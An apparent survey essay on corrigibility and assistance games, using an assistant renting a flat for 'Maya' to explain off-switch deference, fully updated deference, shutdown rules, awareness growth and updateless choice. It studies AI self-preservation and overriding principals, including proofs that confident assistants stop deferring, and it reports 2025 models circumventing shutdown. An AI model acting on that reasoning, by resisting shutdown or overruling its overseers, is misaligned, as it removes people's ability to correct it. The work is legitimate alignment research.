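An assistant that becomes more accurate than its principal will therefore stop asking her. If it is 99 per cent sure that the flat suits Maya, and she errs 5 per cent of the time, signing is worth 1.96 and asking 1.88. If the 99 per cent is justified, Maya would lose a little by insisting on being asked. But suppose the assistant is overconfident, and only 70 per cent of the flats it is this sure about suit her. Signing is then worth 0.8 and asking 1.3, yet the assistant still signs because it calculates with 99 per cent. It doesn't ask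 in either case, so Maya can't tell from its silence whether it is accurate or overconfident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar rule for the case where U can take any value. If the assistant's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the principal chooses noisily, the advantage of waiting over its next best option is:

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which her probability of approving the plan rises with the plan's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The assistant gains from waiting if it is very unsure or if her decisions closely match what is good for her. It loses if it already has a strong view and she is likely to overrule it for no good reason.

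The sizes of the possible gain and loss matter too. If Maya would gain G from a good flat and lose L from a bad one, asking beats signing when L(1 − p)(1 − e) is greater than G × p × e. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure would still ask a Maya who errs 5 per cent of the time if the loss were 20 times the gain. In Neth's hotel example, the gain is larger than the loss. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so the average gain is 45 and the average loss is 5, and he stops asking once more than about 1.2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading. Her answers might mislead because the line is bad or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth adds that a similar example can be built for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

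Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An assistant that defers has to do what the person says, while one that only seeks information can ask and then act against the answer. If 2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by asking her, but will book the hotel even if she says no. The value of information therefore gives Rob a reason to ask Alice but not to obey her. Neth points out that an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may rationally avoid even asking, because the answer might mislead it.

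### Learning preferences, then deferring

In the original game, the assistant's probabilities are given. Benavoli and colleagues add the step in which it learns them. They rebuild the game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. Chance first determines the person's utility function and her errors. Her message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to estimate her utilities, with a margin of uncertainty around each estimate, and looks for an option that may improve on the status quo. It can adopt the new option, keep the status quo, or leave the decision to her. If she decides, she does so with the same kind of error that affected her message.

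| | Assistant certain of her utilities | Assistant uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if her judgement is good enough |

If an assistant is certain that the new option is better, deferring to a person who sometimes errs would replace a sure gain with a chance of one. In Maya's case, p would be 1, and no error rate above zero would be low enough for the assistant to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an assistant must model its own uncertainty to accept supervision from a boundedly rational person. Modelling uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, because an uncertain assistant will still overrule someone whose judgement is poor enough.

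An assistant that produces a single best estimate of her utilities, with no measure of uncertainty, has no reason to defer even if the estimate is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against building assistants on models that make only such point predictions, as standard neural networks do.

They checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy choices. The assistant that used a point estimate never deferred. The three that used different approximations to Bayes' rule all sometimes deferred, with little difference between them. This partly answers another of Neth's objections, that exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for any real assistant. Approximate updating was enough to produce deference, though the problem was small and the assistant had the right kind of model.

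The result holds for two kinds of human error. The first is random noise, much like that in the noisy-choice model. In the second, which involves no randomness, the person can't tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than some threshold, and says so. When this happens, Benavoli and colleagues give the assistant a pair of possible payoffs, each with a small penalty for her indecision. With this kind of error, an assistant that is certain of her preferences has a reason to avoid supervision only when she can't distinguish the options. On clearer choices she will be right, so the assistant loses nothing by letting her decide.

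Asking also takes up the person's time. If each message carries a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs, because the person's answer can't improve on what it would do anyway. An uncertain assistant has to weigh the expected benefit of asking against the penalty, as REVOIR does. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to stay in charge should not penalise the assistant for sending messages.

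How much Maya's supervision helps also depends on how the assistant chooses its proposals. It could propose the flat with the largest expected improvement over her present one, or it could account for her errors and look for a large improvement that she will recognise. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a "corporate" strategy of proposing whatever she is most likely to approve. Maya might then approve a long series of slightly better flats, which would suit a company that charges for each use.

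### Options a person cannot compare

Benavoli and colleagues explain why forced choices make a person with incomplete preferences look error-prone. They model her with two utility functions, which in Maya's case could stand for closeness and quiet. If one option is better on both, she always chooses it. If each is better on one, she can't rank them, and if forced to choose, she combines the two functions using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next.

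Suppose flat A scores 2 points higher than flat B on closeness and 2 points lower on quiet. If Maya gives closeness a weight of w and quiet a weight of 1 − w, she picks A when 2w − 2(1 − w) is positive, which is when w is above 0.5. If w averages 0.55 and typically varies by about 0.1, she will pick A about 69 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will infer that A is slightly better for her and that she chooses wrongly 31 per cent of the time. If it becomes confident of this, it will overrule her when she picks B, although neither choice was a mistake.

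Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the weight varies only slightly, her choices follow almost the same formula as those of a person who makes random errors. The main difference is that the apparent noise is greater when the two utility functions rank the options in opposite orders. An assistant could in principle look for this pattern, but not with a model that assumes the same noise for every pair of options.

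Their solution is to let Maya say that she can't compare the options, and to have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. If she is consistent in this wider sense, no other action scores higher than deferring on all of her utility functions. This guarantee is weaker than in the original game, where deferring was the best action. Several actions may now remain with no basis for choosing among them, and the assistant then takes no action. Maya would keep control of the decision, but she asked for help because she found it hard.

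### When the assistant's model is wrong

The theorems assume that the assistant's probabilities are a sound response to the evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programmer makes a mistake in the part of the system that represents human values. In one example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The assistant has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.

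The faulty assistant remains uncertain about her preferences, but every possibility it considers favours the risky action, so nothing she says or does can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases she loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the pair could gain in the others. An off switch is meant to protect people when other safeguards have failed, but giving her one doesn't help here, because the assistant's beliefs give it no reason to obey. Carey notes that a wrong prior could have the same effect.

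*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a less extreme kind of mistake. In its model, the principal gives an order at each step, and the assistant either follows it or does what it thinks she would really want. The paper proves that the best possible assistant obeys every order only if she never errs. If she sometimes errs, an assistant with the right model eventually learns to follow her good orders and override the bad ones. When she errs more, this assistant has a larger advantage over one that simply obeys, but it takes longer to learn what she wants.

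The simulations tested assistants that had the wrong list of things a person might care about. An assistant with missing items obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if damp is not on the list, Maya's refusal of a damp flat looks like an error to the assistant. An assistant with irrelevant extra items obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many items rather than too few, since a longer list makes the assistant more likely to find a reason for Maya's refusal. However, people cannot list considerations they have not thought of.

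They also propose a way for the assistant to notice that its model is missing something. It obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether the model can explain them. If it often can't, the assistant goes on obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, this improved results when items were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

Carey replies that the check depends on other parts of the system working. Suppose the assistant can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It will seem to predict her orders perfectly, pass its own test, and then repeatedly take the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, it could ignore her instructions to shut down permanently.

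### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off switch is the assistant's only source of information about the person's preferences. A real assistant could also learn about those preferences by reading, asking questions or watching what people do. This leads to an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the response of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to the programme of Russell's group at Berkeley.

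An uncertain assistant defers because the person knows something it doesn't. That reason disappears once the assistant has learned everything it can about her preferences. Any remaining doubt no longer affects its behaviour, because it acts on the average of the possibilities. From then on, it is no easier to correct than a machine with a fixed objective. It may resist being shut down even before then, if it expects to know her preferences better later and so has a reason to keep running.

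Uncertainty does not protect people if the assistant is uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The system would accept information about colours, but no answer would make it give up paperclips.

Making some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve might prevent full updating, but that uncertainty would give the assistant no reason to defer. If nothing Maya does can show whether she prefers closeness or quiet, her answer about flat A can't show it either, so the assistant has no reason to wait for it. The argument for deference depends on her decisions being informative, and an assistant can learn from informative decisions until it no longer needs them.

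Defenders of the second view can reply that an assistant that has correctly learned what people want does not need to defer. Requiring a well-informed assistant to keep accepting corrections it has good reason to think are mistaken would be strange. In Maya's case, if the assistant really is 99 per cent likely to be right, her veto makes her worse off on average.

Critics accept this for an assistant that ends up learning the right values. They worry about one whose prior or learning method leads it to the wrong values however much evidence it sees. They wanted an off switch as insurance against that mistake, and value uncertainty does not provide it. Uncertainty is still useful while the assistant is learning, because it gives the assistant a reason to accept correction as long as its probabilities are roughly right and the person knows more than it does. After that, the outcome depends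 on whether the designers chose a good prior and a good model of human behaviour, and deference was supposed to make getting these right less pressing.

### A separate rule for shutting down

Some researchers would therefore make shutdown a separate requirement instead of deriving it from uncertainty. In Carey's example, if designers hard-code the assistant to obey shutdown instructions, the person can expect a gain of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the assistant down if it does something else. But a faulty assistant that can avoid situations where the shutdown button works will do so. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly, and a reward that only offsets what it would lose fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the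 rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

Benavoli and colleagues identify a related problem with scoring obedience and usefulness as a single number. If obeying a shutdown instruction earns a fixed bonus, the benefits of enough other tasks can outweigh it. If the bonus is infinite, the assistant can no longer tell one useful action from another. They propose ranking actions first by whether they comply with the instruction, and using usefulness only to break ties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet a standard set of five conditions for safe shutdown in every case, and proposes several rewards in strict order of priority.

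Strict priorities work better for some rules than others. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an assistant with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car, because every journey carries some risk. The rule "shut down when told" is clearer, but their analysis leaves out time, so it doesn't cover an assistant that acts now to prevent anyone from giving the instruction later.

In an experiment that Benavoli and colleagues describe, researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that asking for the next task would lead to their being shut down. Several models from 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. People therefore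 can't assume that models will comply with shutdown instructions. The experiment didn't test Russell's proposal, though, because nobody had built these models to hold explicit probabilities over a principal's values.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an assistant can have a reason to act without asking, even if the person never makes mistakes and both want the same thing.

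In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

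If the assistant always asks, she should say no on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The pair's expected payoff is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Her answers stay the same, but the pair now gains 3 from legacy code on version 1.0, which raises the expected payoff to 1.75.

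Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Yet giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When she sees only the first digit, the best assistant always asks. When she sees the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 because her more precise answers let them avoid the single worst outcome, but only if she can infer from being asked that the code is of the dangerous type. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also reduce deference. If either of them can pass on everything they know, the other can safely make all the decisions.

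These policies are by definition the best ones for the payoff that the pair share. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise it could harm her. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees fail when the person and the assistant have different beliefs about the world, and leave the problem to future work.

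The best policies often require the person to understand why the assistant is asking. Suppose Maya's assistant signs for flats in good condition without asking her, and consults her only when it suspects damp. Being consulted is then a sign of possible damp, but she may treat it as routine and approve a flat she would otherwise have refused. Garber and colleagues model a person who decides from her own information and ignores what the assistant's deferring reveals. They consider her more realistic than a perfect reasoner, since in experiments people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to think only one or two steps ahead about each other.

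With a person like this, extra information can make the pair worse off. A new detail may lead her to reject an action that is bad on average, even though it is good in the cases where the assistant asks. An assistant that foresees this could have a reason to keep her less informed. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer less, so the odd effects in the other examples don't depend on her inferring anything from its questions.

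## Third view: revise the assistant's assumptions when new possibilities appear

Both views so far start from a list of things Maya might care about, so neither covers damp, which nobody had listed. The check that Milli and colleagues propose may show the assistant that something is missing, and a friend who knows old buildings may eventually mention damp. The assistant then has to decide what its probabilities should be, and whether to stick to plans it made using the wrong list. On the third view, it should work out what its prior ought to have been and follow the plan that would have been best given that prior.

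### Why updating cannot add a value

Bayes' rule multiplies the assistant's 0.5 for closeness and 0.5 for quiet by how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. As with the conservationist and her moth, this can't add a new hypothesis to the list. If a programmer later adds damp with a probability of zero, it will stay at zero, because zero times anything is zero.

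Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, break ordinary updating into two requirements. A person who learns something should become certain of it, and her probabilities conditional on it should stay as they were. Both requirements apply only to propositions she already had in mind. So does a more flexible version, in which evidence makes a proposition more likely without making it certain.

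Being unaware of damp also differs from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen, and would happily bet all her wealth against it. Someone who has never thought of the event has no view on whether it will happen.

One possible repair is to reserve some probability for a "catch-all" hypothesis, such as "she cares most about something else". This works well when the unknown items are all of the same kind. In one of Schipper's examples, a person draws balls from an urn and expects red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. When she draws a green ball, she can divide the last 1/4 between green and colours she still hasn't seen, without changing the probabilities of red and blue.

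Steele and Stefánsson doubt that catch-alls solve the general problem. To define "everything else", a person seems to need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she knows, and she doesn't have one. They accept that people can hold such vague hypotheses, but see no proof that rationality requires it. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues instead that orthodox Bayesianism suits awareness growth particularly well, because becoming aware consists in learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities. Even if de Canson is right, an assistant that gives "something else" a probability of 0.2 can't tell whether flat A or flat B is better on that hypothesis until it knows what the something else is.

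### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known rule for adding a possibility comes from *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013). When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she reduces the probabilities of the old hypotheses in proportion to their size, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the assistant becomes aware that damp is a possibility and gives it a probability of 0.2, two old hypotheses at 0.5 each fall to 0.4 each. Ordinary updating does the reverse when evidence rules out a hypothesis, dividing its probability among the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their size.

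This can change the assistant's advice. Suppose flat A is damp, flat B is dry, and B is better by 2 if damp matters most to Maya. The two flats were tied before. Now A is better by 2 with probability 0.4 and B is better by 2 with probability 0.6, so B is ahead by 0.4 on average.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a possible state of the world assigns an outcome to each available act. If Maya can take either of two flats, and each could turn out peaceful or noisy, there are four states. When she realises that either flat could also turn out damp, there are nine. Their main assumption is that the discovery doesn't change her preference between two options that give the same result in all the new states.

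Two bets with the same prize, one on closeness and one on quiet, show why this preserves the ratios. Someone who thinks the two equally likely doesn't mind which bet she holds. Neither bet pays if damp turns out to matter most, so hearing about damp gives her no reason to prefer either, and she must still think closeness and quiet equally likely. The argument also works for unequal odds if the prizes are adjusted to match.

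The rule does not determine how much probability damp should get. If the assistant gave it 0.5, the others would fall to 0.25 each. That would also satisfy the rule, but it would put flat B ahead by 1 instead of 0.4. Karni and Vierø reply, fairly, that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's prior either, but Maya's assistant still needs a way to choose the number.

The original rule also assumes that everything on the old list remains possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed for discoveries that rule out some old states as well as adding new ones.

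### When the discovery favours an old hypothesis

The rule fails if the new possibility is itself a reason to favour one old hypothesis over another. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. He has seen nothing new, but an affair should now seem less likely relative to warm friendship.

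The same thing could happen to Maya's assistant. Suppose it sees her refuse a noisy flat close to her office. With a β of 1, the refusal makes it 88 per cent confident that she prefers quiet, since someone who prefers closeness would refuse only 12 per cent of the time. Then it learns that the flat was damp and that some people can't stand damp, whether they prefer quiet or closeness. If one person in five is like this, and such a person would refuse the flat 88 per cent of the time, the chance of a refusal from someone who prefers closeness rises from 12 to 27 per cent. The assistant's confidence that Maya prefers quiet should then fall from 88 to 76 per cent.

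In this case, the assistant can keep its original prior of 50–50 between closeness and quiet. It only has to add damp to that prior and work through the old evidence again. Another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples involves no past choice to reinterpret. A person wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. She then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which she associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

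Defenders of the rule can say that in these cases awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and separate learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing happens to the film-goer between the two steps that could count as learning. They conclude that the rule holds when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between the old hypotheses, which is often true but has to be judged case by case.

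Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* raises a different problem, that it can be unclear which ratio to keep. A visitor hears someone singing in the shower of a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She thinks the singer is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to her that there may be a second tenant. It seems natural for the landlord and Bob to lose probability equally, which keeps them as likely as each other but makes the singer more likely to be a tenant than the landlord.

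In another case, she believes that a coin has a lion on its tails side, then becomes aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. Her probability for heads should stay at 0.5, and only her probability for the lion should fall. The two cases have the same logical structure but call for different answers, so Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on the rule could get both right.

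An assistant could easily face this problem with Maya. Suppose it thought she was equally likely to put closeness or comfort first, and noise was the only discomfort it had considered. When it hears about damp, it could treat it like the second tenant and change its probabilities to 0.4 for closeness, 0.4 for quiet and 0.2 for dryness. Or it could treat damp like Stonehenge, as another kind of discomfort, and change them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Flat B is ahead by 0.4 with the first set of numbers, but the flats are still tied with the second. The right choice depends on why the assistant started at 50–50. If it knew that half of all tenants put their commute first, closeness should stay at 0.5.

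Mahtani thinks that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Someone visiting what looks like communal accommodation for the first time would be only mildly surprised to meet a second tenant. A close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished, even if neither visitor had thought about it beforehand. Mahtani's view is that their earlier attitudes explain the difference and should guide what they believe afterwards. An assistant could apply this by telling Maya about damp, then using very different probabilities depending on whether she shrugs or shudders.

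In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) answers Mahtani by splitting the process into two stages. A person first revises her set of possibilities, then extends her beliefs to cover the new set. A rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and needs a theory of the first. In Maya's case, the assistant would have to settle whether damp is a kind of discomfort before changing any probabilities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew is less hopeful of finding a single rule. The standard arguments for how to respond to evidence all support the same rule, but he finds that they support different rules for awareness growth.

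Schipper shows that even a small doubt about the prior can make a person appear to break the rule. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in a prior that gives two hypotheses equal probability, and 10 per cent confident in one that makes the first hypothesis twice as likely as the second. She acts on whichever prior she trusts most. She then becomes aware of a new distinction, and can think of ten ways to extend the even prior to cover it but only one way to extend the other. If she splits the 90 per cent equally among the ten versions of the even prior, each gets 9 per cent, so she switches to the other prior, which still has 10 per cent. The switch depends on her acting on a single prior. If she averaged over all the priors, weighted by her confidence in them, the ratio between the old hypotheses would not change.

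People seem to follow reverse Bayesianism in some circumstances and abandon it in others. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants eventually replaced their whole picture of the old world when a change of regime was possible. When the new world contained elements of the old one, Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from the rule. To predict people, an assistant needs evidence about how they revise their beliefs, but this evidence doesn't settle how the assistant should revise its own.

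### Updateless choice

An assistant may have made commitments before it knew about damp, such as telling a landlord that it will walk away if the rent goes above a certain figure. Such a commitment can be valuable because the landlord believes it, and it loses that value if he expects the assistant to reconsider. Updateless choice is a theory of when to stick to these commitments.

The usual illustration is a bet with someone who is very good at predicting people. She tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the player $1,000, but only if she predicted that the player would have paid on heads. A player with a policy of paying can expect 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, while a player with a policy of refusing gets nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying costs the player $100 and brings nothing in return.

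A player who acts on what she now knows will refuse, and since the other person can predict this, she never gets the $1,000. An updateless player follows the policy that was best according to her prior, before the toss, so she pays. She knows the coin landed heads, but she doesn't let this change the probabilities she uses to compare policies.

If nobody is predicting the player, the two approaches normally agree, because the best policy from the prior is to act on the evidence as it comes in. They lead to different choices when somebody else's behaviour depends on what the player would do, which is common in bargaining. An assistant choosing between flats A and B for Maya can therefore ignore the difference, but one haggling over the rent may not be able to.

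### Chicken with a crazy predictor

Updateless choice relies heavily on the prior, which is a problem if the prior leaves out a possibility. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed the open-minded version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worried about commitment races, in which AI systems rush to commit before their rivals do. A system that commits early has had little time to think and may not have conceived of, for instance, an opponent with an unusual idea of fairness.

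Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare to keep going. One driver, the predictor, moves first but can perfectly predict how the other, Alice, will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and they crash. A normal predictor dares if Alice would swerve in response, and swerves if she would dare. Alice therefore does best against a normal predictor with a policy of always daring.

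Suppose there is also a crazy predictor, who dares no matter what Alice would do. (This predictor needn't be irrational, and may just have unusual preferences.) Let p be the prior probability that Alice is facing the crazy type. If her policy is to dare, she gets 0 against the normal type and −10 against the crazy type, so her expected payoff is −10 × p. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both types will dare and she gets −1 either way. Daring is therefore the better policy only when p is below 1/10.

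In the version with unawareness, Alice has never considered that the predictor might be the crazy type. She expects a payoff of 0 from daring and −1 from swerving, so she decides to dare. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought impossible, and she realises that the predictor may be crazy.

A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan. She risks a crash, and the plan may no longer make sense, for example if she has discovered a rule that forbids her planned move. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the start, had she thought of it, and follows the best policy under that revised prior. If she decides the probability should have been 0.2, daring was worth −2 all along, so she swerves.

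Revising the prior in this way is different from updating on what she has just seen. If she decides that the crazy type should have had a probability of 0.05, daring is worth −0.5 and is still the better policy. The open-minded Alice therefore dares, even though the predictor in front of her is almost certainly crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her daring and swerved. She accepts the crash because the same policy protects her in the 95 per cent of cases where the predictor is normal.

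| How Alice decides | Expected value if p is 0.05 | Expected value if p is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the move she has just seen | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | −0.5 | −2 |
| Open-minded | −0.5 | −1 |

The open-minded policy is never worse than the other two when judged by the revised prior, because it is defined as the best policy by that prior. The result is only as good as the prior, and Macé, Clifton and Kollin leave open how to choose it. They mention treating all the types as equally likely, which would give the crazy predictor a probability of 1/2, but call this unrealistic. A slightly more realistic Alice would consider how opponents come to be the way they are, and how often that process produces one who dares regardless. Macé, Clifton and Kollin also consider keeping the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses, but accept the objections to making this a general rule.

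### Exploitation through awareness growth

The normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If she would revise her probability for the crazy type to 0.2, the predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of that type and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent exploitable if an opponent gains by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than it would have by keeping its old policy. They also describe an agent that is open-minded unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it returns to its old policy. In Chicken, such an agent always dares. It can't be exploited, but with p at 0.2 its policy is worth −2, although a policy worth −1 was available. No method of choosing a policy can guarantee both the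 best policy under the revised prior and immunity to exploitation.

By swerving, Alice loses 1 if the predictor is normal and saves 9 if it is crazy. With p at 0.2, she loses 0.8 and saves 1.8 on average. Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer the open-minded policy for this reason. If Alice endorses her revised prior, it is worth being exploited by some opponents to avoid crashing into others. She would have made the same choice if she had known about both types from the beginning.

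Critics can object that this reopens the commitment race. If agents revise their priors when they meet strange behaviour, others have a reason to behave strangely. A landlord who wants a higher rent might announce an unheard-of principle that forbids him to negotiate, hoping that the assistant will add people like him to its prior and agree to his price. Defenders can answer that this works only if such people deserved a substantial prior probability. An assistant that concludes they are rare will still refuse, even if it is now fairly sure that this landlord is one of them. That answer assumes the assistant can judge how common such people are without being influenced by the landlord's announcement, which is hard when it is considering them only because of that announcement.

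People also disagree about how much an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) can learn. In the discussion of Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one participant argued that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually giving up the prior. Demski, who worries about an AI system that is stuck with a bad version of the human prior, replied that an agent facing many similar decisions can be updateless in some and learn in others. This looks like a sensible compromise, but it leaves the agent to decide when to learn. A related question is whether an open-minded agent would choose to stay open-minded. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents using several versions of UDT keep their properties over time.

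### Open-mindedness about values

Everything so far concerns changes in probabilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask whether agents should be open-minded about their values too, and leave the question for later work. The question still seems open. Demski's short entry on open-minded updatelessness, last edited in May 2026, describes the idea as allowing some changes in probabilities and does not mention values.

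Part of the question is easy for an assistant, because it has beliefs about Maya's values. When it adds damp to the list, its goal of serving her stays the same and only its probabilities change. If she would always have hated damp, the assistant's old prior was wrong about her, and it can ask, as Alice does, what that prior should have been.

The right response is less clear when Maya's values themselves change. Suppose she has never cared about gardens, moves into a flat that has one, and a year later can't imagine living without it. The assistant made no mistake about her at the start, so "the prior it should have had" does not obviously include a love of gardens. If it had promised a landlord that she would stay for three years in a flat without a garden, it would have to decide whether to judge that promise by the values she had then or the ones she has now.

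The theory of awareness growth mostly sets this case aside. Karni and Vierø assume that becoming aware of new outcomes doesn't alter how a person ranks gambles over the old ones. Schipper reports that a 2017 experiment by Ma and Schipper tested this assumption and could not reject it, but the participants only became aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, not of anything that could change their outlook on life. Mahtani likewise doesn't try to explain transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about in ways she couldn't have foreseen. Schipper's model goes a little further by letting a person who has such an experience switch to a different prior, but the switch still changes only her beliefs.

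Treating values like hypotheses creates a problem of scale. To choose the best policy from the beginning, the assistant would have to average over the values Maya might come to have, which requires comparing how much is at stake under each. A utility function alone doesn't determine this, because multiplying all of its numbers by ten leaves her choices the same but makes that set of values count ten times as much in the average. The assistant was already assuming a common scale when it gave her 2 units for closeness on one hypothesis and 2 for quiet on the other. That assumption is fairly harmless when comparing two flats, but much less so when comparing Maya with a person she might become.

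Revised values are also harder to check than revised probabilities. An open-minded agent judges its old prior by its current standards. If the assistant adopts a bad prior about damp, it can notice the mistake when flats turn out drier or wetter than it expected. But suppose an estate agent shows Maya one sea view after another until she cares about little else. By her new standards, she was wrong not to care about sea views before, and she may well be grateful to him. She would probably approve of any thorough enough change to her values, so her approval is weak evidence that the change was good.

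Macé, Clifton and Kollin touch on this when they list reasons an open-minded agent might decide to become closed-minded. One is that staying open could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. Maya might reasonably ask her assistant to tell her about damp, mould and anything else she has overlooked. She might also ask it to remind her, after she has seen five homes with sea views, what she said she wanted before she met the estate agent.

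## When people do not know their own beliefs: which prior should the assistant use?

On the open-minded view, an assistant should follow the plan that would have been best given the prior it should have started with. If the assistant is acting for Maya, that prior is presumably related to her own beliefs, but she may not know what they are, just as the walker didn't know how likely she thought rain was. Most people would find it even harder to say how often they think landlords bluff. Abram Demski discussed this as a problem for alignment in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, posted in August 2024.

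### A known utility function and an unknown prior

Demski imagines that researchers have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a machine that maximises it using updateless decision theory (UDT). They only have to choose the machine's prior.

One option is a very broad prior, such as the Solomonoff prior, which spreads probability over every world that a computer program could generate and favours simpler programs. An assistant with this prior would sacrifice things people value for the sake of worlds nobody believes in. An assistant whose prior already contains a lot of knowledge might instead refuse bargains that people would want it to make. For example, if its prior includes the result of a coin toss, it has no reason to honour a bet on that toss. The natural compromise is to use exactly the prior that people have, but people can't write theirs down.

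The machine therefore has to study people and estimate their prior. Suppose researchers have narrowed that prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, although the machine will be able to. Suppose one candidate is so bad that even a 50–50 mixture of the two would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the other. Demski concludes that the machine should find out which candidate is right and use it, instead of keeping the mixture as its permanent prior.

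Suppose a promoter invites Maya to put her savings into a scheme. Success would be worth 300 to her, and losing the savings would cost her 100. Her assistant knows both figures but doesn't know what she believes about such schemes. The two candidate priors are that they always pay out and that they are always frauds. If the assistant keeps the mixture and weights both priors equally, the expected value of investing is 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 = 100, so it invests.

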